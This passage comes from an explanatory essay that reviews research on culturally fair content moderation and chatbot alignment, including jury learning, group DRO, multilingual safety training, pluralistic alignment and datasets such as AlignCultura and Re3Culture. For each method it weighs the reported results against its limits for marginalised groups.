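The system also predicted the combined ratings of the targeted groups 22% better than a system that ignored who the annotators were. Questions about people's online experiences, such as whether anyone had targeted them with toxic content, were as useful as demographic details. Such questions could help in countries where it is dangerous to record someone's sexuality.

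But the system finds members of a targeted group by matching the group's name against the annotators' demographic descriptions. If nobody has recorded which annotators are gay, it can't look up their ratings. The descriptions covered how important religion was to each annotator but apparently not which religion they followed, and they didn't cover caste, so the system would probably find nobody to consult about a comment on Muslims or Dalits. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) avoids personal questions by clustering annotators according to how much they agree with one another, but the developer then doesn't know which cluster contains the people a comment attacks.

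*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose judgement counts. The system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would label a comment. The developer specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, divided evenly between four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws simulated jurors who fit that description, predicts their labels, and combines them into a verdict. It can change the jury to suit the topic, for example by including religious people when a comment is about religion. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict.

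Eighteen moderators of online communities chose the makeup of juries to judge whether comments were toxic, and a system predicted each juror's view. Compared with the annotators of a large toxicity dataset, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people, which changed the verdict on 14% of the comments. The system's average prediction error was 0.62, against 1.05 for a standard model that learned only the combined labels.

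The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new verdicts were better. A moderator could seat Aboriginal Australians to judge posts about them, but a ministry could use the same software to seat only conservative men. Gordon and colleagues claim progress only "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor". Nobody can seat people missing from the dataset. The simulated jurors also don't deliberate, so none of them can explain to the others why a word hurts.

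Similar choices arise in training chatbots. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), researchers built five versions of one dataset, each with a different rule for settling disagreements between raters, and report trade-offs involving safety and inclusivity. How a company combines labels is therefore a decision about values, even if the company treats it as a technical detail.

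Fleisig et al. and Gordon et al. measured how accurately a system predicts people's judgements. Their results are useful evidence about whose views a filter reflects, but they don't show that targeted people received less abuse or that the filter suited any particular culture.

### Training for the worst-served group

Keeping a minority's labels achieves little if training then ignores them. Training normally minimises the average error, which a small group barely affects. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the error for whichever group the model serves worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define the goal in a formula equivalent to this one:

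$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable values, $g$ for a group and $n_g$ for the number of training examples from that group. The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is about example $x_i$, whose correct label is $y_i$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the highest average loss in any group as small as possible.

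Suppose that 90% of the examples come from one group and 10% from another, and that a developer has to choose between two models:

| | Error, large group | Error, small group | Average error | Worst group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.187 | 0.25 |

Model A's average error is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.15, and model B's is 0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.187. Average training therefore selects A, while worst-group training selects B. On 1,000 posts, B would make 72 more mistakes about the large group's posts and 35 fewer about the small group's. If the extra mistakes hide some jokes and the avoided ones would have left threats online, most people would probably accept that trade-off. The formula reflects this difference only if the developer includes the seriousness of each mistake in the loss.

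Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on tasks unrelated to cultural values. In one, a model classified people in photographs as having blond or dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures were of blond men, so a model could do well on average by associating blond hair with women. With ordinary training, accuracy was 95.8% on average but 37.8% in the group with the lowest accuracy. Worst-group training raised that group's accuracy to 86.7% and lowered the average to 93.5%.

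This worked only when the researchers also used a strong penalty on large values in the network to stop the model from memorising its training data. Without that penalty, both kinds of training left the worst group at 41.1%. A large network can memorise every training example, which leaves no training error to reduce in any group.

Researchers have since applied the idea to the preference training used for chatbots. *RLHF* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes a version that gives more weight to any group whose preferences the model currently fits badly. It reports that this narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served demographic groups by 34% without lowering the average result. *TPO* (2026) describes a related method meant to make models more reliable across different users and settings, but claims only that it "may help" underrepresented groups.

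The method requires a group label for every training example, so somebody has to decide which groups exist. The Singapore study did not include gay Singaporeans as a group, so the method could not have identified them as the worst-served group, however badly a model treated them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, also warns that if one group's labels contain much more noise than the others', the model either learns the noise or never equalises errors across the groups. In the Hindi project, worst-group training would have pushed the model especially hard to reproduce the rural workers' muddled answers.

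A more basic limit appears when one group labels another's ordinary life harmful. Suppose a large group labels every photograph of a gay wedding harmful, and a small group of gay users labels every one harmless. The filter must make a single decision about each photograph for everyone. If it blocks a share $p$ of them, its error is $1 - p$ by the large group's labels and $p$ by the small group's. The larger error is smallest when $p$ is one half, so worst-group training would favour blocking half of the photographs, for no reason connected with the weddings. Average training would block all of them.

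Giving each group its own filter would reduce both errors to zero, but it would also let the large group remove gay couples from everything it sees. Neither solution depends on whether a wedding harms anyone. The method also doesn't distinguish vulnerable groups from hostile ones. If a small sect labelled all pictures of unveiled women harmful, it might be the worst-served group, in which case training would move the filter towards its view.

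Sagawa and colleagues' results show that training can make accuracy more equal across groups when it is measured against each group's own labels. The researchers did not measure cultural fit or harm to marginalised people.

### Training on global and local harms

*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) separates harms that people recognise everywhere from those that take local knowledge to recognise. Paid native speakers of eight languages wrote 7,419 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and labelled each one global or local. A Spanish prompt asking how many laundry capsules a person would have to eat to die is global. A Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao shouldn't receive an education is local, because seeing the harm depends on knowing that the Badjao are an indigenous people whom the education system has left out.

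The researchers took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language and had a language model write variations on them. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. The researchers then trained a small model called Aya 23 in six of the languages, first on the preferred answers and then on the pairs of answers. About 15% of the training data concerned safety, and the rest was ordinary requests.

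On a common set of translated prompts, harmful answers fell by 54.7%. In a general test, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 71% of the time, so the model had not become safer just by refusing everything. The researchers also trained versions on only one type of harm:

| Share of harmful answers | Trained on global harms | Trained on local harms | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
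| To prompts about local harms | 10.7% | 7.6% | 10.6% |
| To prompts about global harms | 12.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

Training on local harms alone reduced both local and global harms the most. If this holds for other models, a developer with a limited budget could begin with local examples and still reduce global harms. Aakanksha and colleagues can't fully explain the result and call for more research.

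In French, harmful answers fell by 32.1% overall but increased for local prompts. Native speakers who checked a sample considered 30.5% of the trained model's answers harmful, about twice GPT-4's figure of 14.4%. The researchers regard the native speakers and GPT-4 as largely in agreement because they gave the same verdict on 79.7% of the answers. Both found a large improvement, but a company that relied on GPT-4 would have counted about half as many harmful answers as native speakers did.

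The study measured harm, not cultural fit. The general test used translated English prompts that the researchers had chosen to be free of cultural nuances, so passing it required little knowledge of local customs. The published results are broken down by language and type of harm, so they don't show whether indigenous people, women or religious minorities benefited equally.

The word "local" is also used narrowly here, for attacks that outsiders might not recognise, such as the one on the Badjao. In that case, using local knowledge also helps protect a minority. But if annotators labelled criticism of a religious custom a local harm, as some did in the Southeast Asian safety test, training would teach the model to avoid such criticism.

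### Several views, a chosen view or a matching distribution

A developer can also give up the idea that a model should have one answer to a question about values. This approach is known as pluralistic alignment. In a 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three versions:

- Overton pluralism: the model presents the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
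- Steerable pluralism: the model answers from a perspective that somebody has selected.
- Distributional pluralism: over many answers, the model expresses each view about as often as people in a population hold it.

Suppose a woman in Seoul asks whether she has to spend Chuseok, the autumn harvest festival, cooking for her husband's family. Daughters-in-law have traditionally done this work, and many now object to it. A model that presents several views could describe how some families still expect daughters-in-law to cook, some divide the work, and others buy the food or have given up the ceremony. She would learn what her options are and what her in-laws might say about each.

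But somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. If the developer includes only widely accepted views, the model may leave out those of a small minority. If the developer includes almost every view, the model may list contempt for gay people as a reasonable opinion when a gay man asks whether his relationship is wrong.

Steering gives a married woman in Korea more control if she does it herself. She could ask the model how a traditional aunt would see the matter and then how a feminist friend would. Steering works badly if the company does it for her, because a system that relied only on her sex, marital status and country might advise her to start cooking early.

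Matching a distribution is useful for simulating a survey but is an odd way to give advice, because the view a user heard would depend on chance and not on her own opinions, as in the example of the thousand people.

The data for these methods has gaps. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* observes that datasets with several defensible answers often contain little evidence about which communities hold each view. With such a dataset, a developer can check that an answer includes three opinions about Chuseok, but not whether any of them comes from daughters-in-law. *MixDPO* (2026), which lets some preferences count more than others in training, warns that average alignment scores can hide differences between subgroups. Checking for a range of views also doesn't measure harm, since an answer can include many views and still demean the person who asked.

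### Two models that review each other's answers

Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, left the models' training alone and changed how they reach an answer. They used about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The procedure, which they call debate, has four steps:

1. Two small models each receive a country, a rule of etiquette and a story. They answer whether the characters' behaviour fits the rule, with "yes", "no" or "neither".
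2. Each model comments on the other's answer.
3. Each answers again after receiving both comments.
4. If they still disagree, a larger model reads the exchange and decides.

Models with different training often make different mistakes, so one may correct the other. The researchers tried all 21 pairs of seven small models. Both models in a pair were right at the outset 29.5% of the time, and after exchanging comments 63.7% of the time. The table also compares accuracy in African and Islamic countries with accuracy in English-speaking ones, where 1 would mean equal accuracy:

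| | Average accuracy | African and Islamic countries, relative to English-speaking ones |
|---|---|---|
| One small model, without the rule | 48.6% | 0.824 |
| One small model, with the rule | 66.9% | 0.937 |
| Two small models after debate | 76.3% | 0.952 |
| The larger model alone, with the rule | 79.2% | 0.949 |

Debate did clearly better than a single small model, but on average it did worse than the larger model that judged it. Only a few pairs of models beat the larger one, so a company that could afford to run the larger model would usually have got better results by using it directly. Most of the improvement in equality came from telling the models the rule. In ordinary use, somebody would have to supply the right rule for each conversation, for example from a database like SafeWorld's.

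Ki and colleagues use "equitable" to mean that accuracy is similar across groups of countries. They did not compare women with men, or minorities with majorities, within a country. For example, if a rule says that a wife should serve guests before she eats, and in the story she sits down and eats with them, the correct answer is "no" because she broke the rule. A correct answer shows knowledge of the custom but not necessarily approval of it, so the study measured cultural knowledge and not harm.

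### AlignCultura

In *AlignCultura*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) come closest to measuring cultural fit and harm together. They took questions from Banerjee and colleagues' test of cultural harm and sorted them by UNESCO's categories of culture. A Llama model wrote extra questions for categories with few examples. GPT-4.1 wrote the answers, and the Llama model rejected any it didn't rate as helpful, harmless and honest. This produced 1,500 questions and answers in English. One question is whether families should serve alcohol at all their gatherings. A good answer explains that practices vary and suggests considering the guests' religion and preferences.

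The researchers used the dataset to compare existing models. CultureLLM and CulturePark had received extra training on cultural material, while Qwen3-8B was an ordinary open model.

| | Qwen3-8B | CultureLLM | CulturePark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (win rate) | 73.3% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| Unsafe answers | 14.5% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| Answers with stereotypes | 19.6% | 13.7% | 10.9% |
| Answers that treat a varied culture as uniform | 23.5% | 18.4% | 15.8% |
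| Answers with at least one cultural failure | 54.9% | 41.2% | 36.4% |

The culturally trained models were more helpful and less likely to stereotype people, which suggests that the two aims needn't conflict on questions like these. But CulturePark still failed in some way on more than a third of the questions. Claude 3 Opus, an old general-purpose model from Anthropic, was slightly more helpful (81.3%) and gave slightly fewer unsafe answers (8.9%), so cultural training may not be the only way to get such results.

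The questions also leave out most of the difficult subjects. Two headings for festivals contain 771 of the 1,500 questions, while opera and musical instruments have one question each. The other headings include food, crafts, design, and libraries and related institutions. No heading covers marriage, inheritance or authority in the family, where customs most often restrict women.

AI models did the scoring, and the safety score counts answers as unsafe if they are culturally insensitive, biased or exclusionary. An answer that upset elders by supporting their daughter could therefore count against a model in the same way as one that insulted the daughter. The researchers counted stereotypes but did not report which groups were stereotyped. The score might still have risen if a model treated Indians in general better but Dalits worse. Kashyap and colleagues acknowledge that pursuing helpfulness,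 harmlessness and honesty together doesn't fully capture diversity within cultures or disputes about norms.

### Re3Culture

The most recent of these projects tries to improve the target of alignment rather than the training. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* introduced the Re3Culture dataset in October 2026, built with more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants completed questionnaires about their values, then chose questions they considered important, distinctive and realistic in their own culture. For each question, they ranked the relevant values, wrote an answer and listed responses to avoid. The dataset contains more than 6,000 answers.

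The findings give reasons to doubt methods that rely on general surveys. Participants' questionnaire answers correctly predicted how they would rank two values in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their priorities also changed with the topic. They ranked conformity above self-direction in questions about law and rights, but put self-direction far ahead in questions about personal life choices. A model that learned from a questionnaire that a society values conformity could therefore misjudge what people there think about a woman who wants to live alone.

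Demographic groups within a culture differed from each other almost as much as whole cultures did (0.306 against 0.354 on the same measure). As in earlier studies, language models that simulated the participants reduced this variety. They matched adults under 45 better than older people and, in Singapore, matched Chinese, Malays and Indians better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly all the cultures tested, they also matched what participants thought their community expected better than what participants themselves valued. A company that used simulated people to save money would probably get a more conventional picture of the society than its members would give.

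Asking people which of two answers they prefer isn't a reliable substitute. In an analysis of an older dataset of conversations about values and controversial subjects, only 11.4% of users' explanations of their choices mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. Training on such choices may teach a model to write clearer answers but teach it little about the culture.

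Re3Culture has no measure of harm to marginalised groups, and nobody has yet shown that training on it reduces bias. The researchers sought variety in age, gender and either region or ethnicity, but these criteria don't include sexual orientation or disability. They also screened participants for sustained ties to the culture, using self-reported identity as one of several signs. This screening keeps out people who know little about the culture, but it might also exclude someone who cut ties with the culture because of how they were treated in it.

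The dataset could still help researchers study cultural fit and harm together, because participants answered both for themselves and for their community. Researchers could look for questions on which, for example, older women in Japan reject what they believe others expect of them, and check whether a model's answers match the women's own views or those expectations. They would then have to ask the women what harm the model's advice would do them. The paper recommends treating information about a community as a starting assumption that "should not override a user's expressed values".
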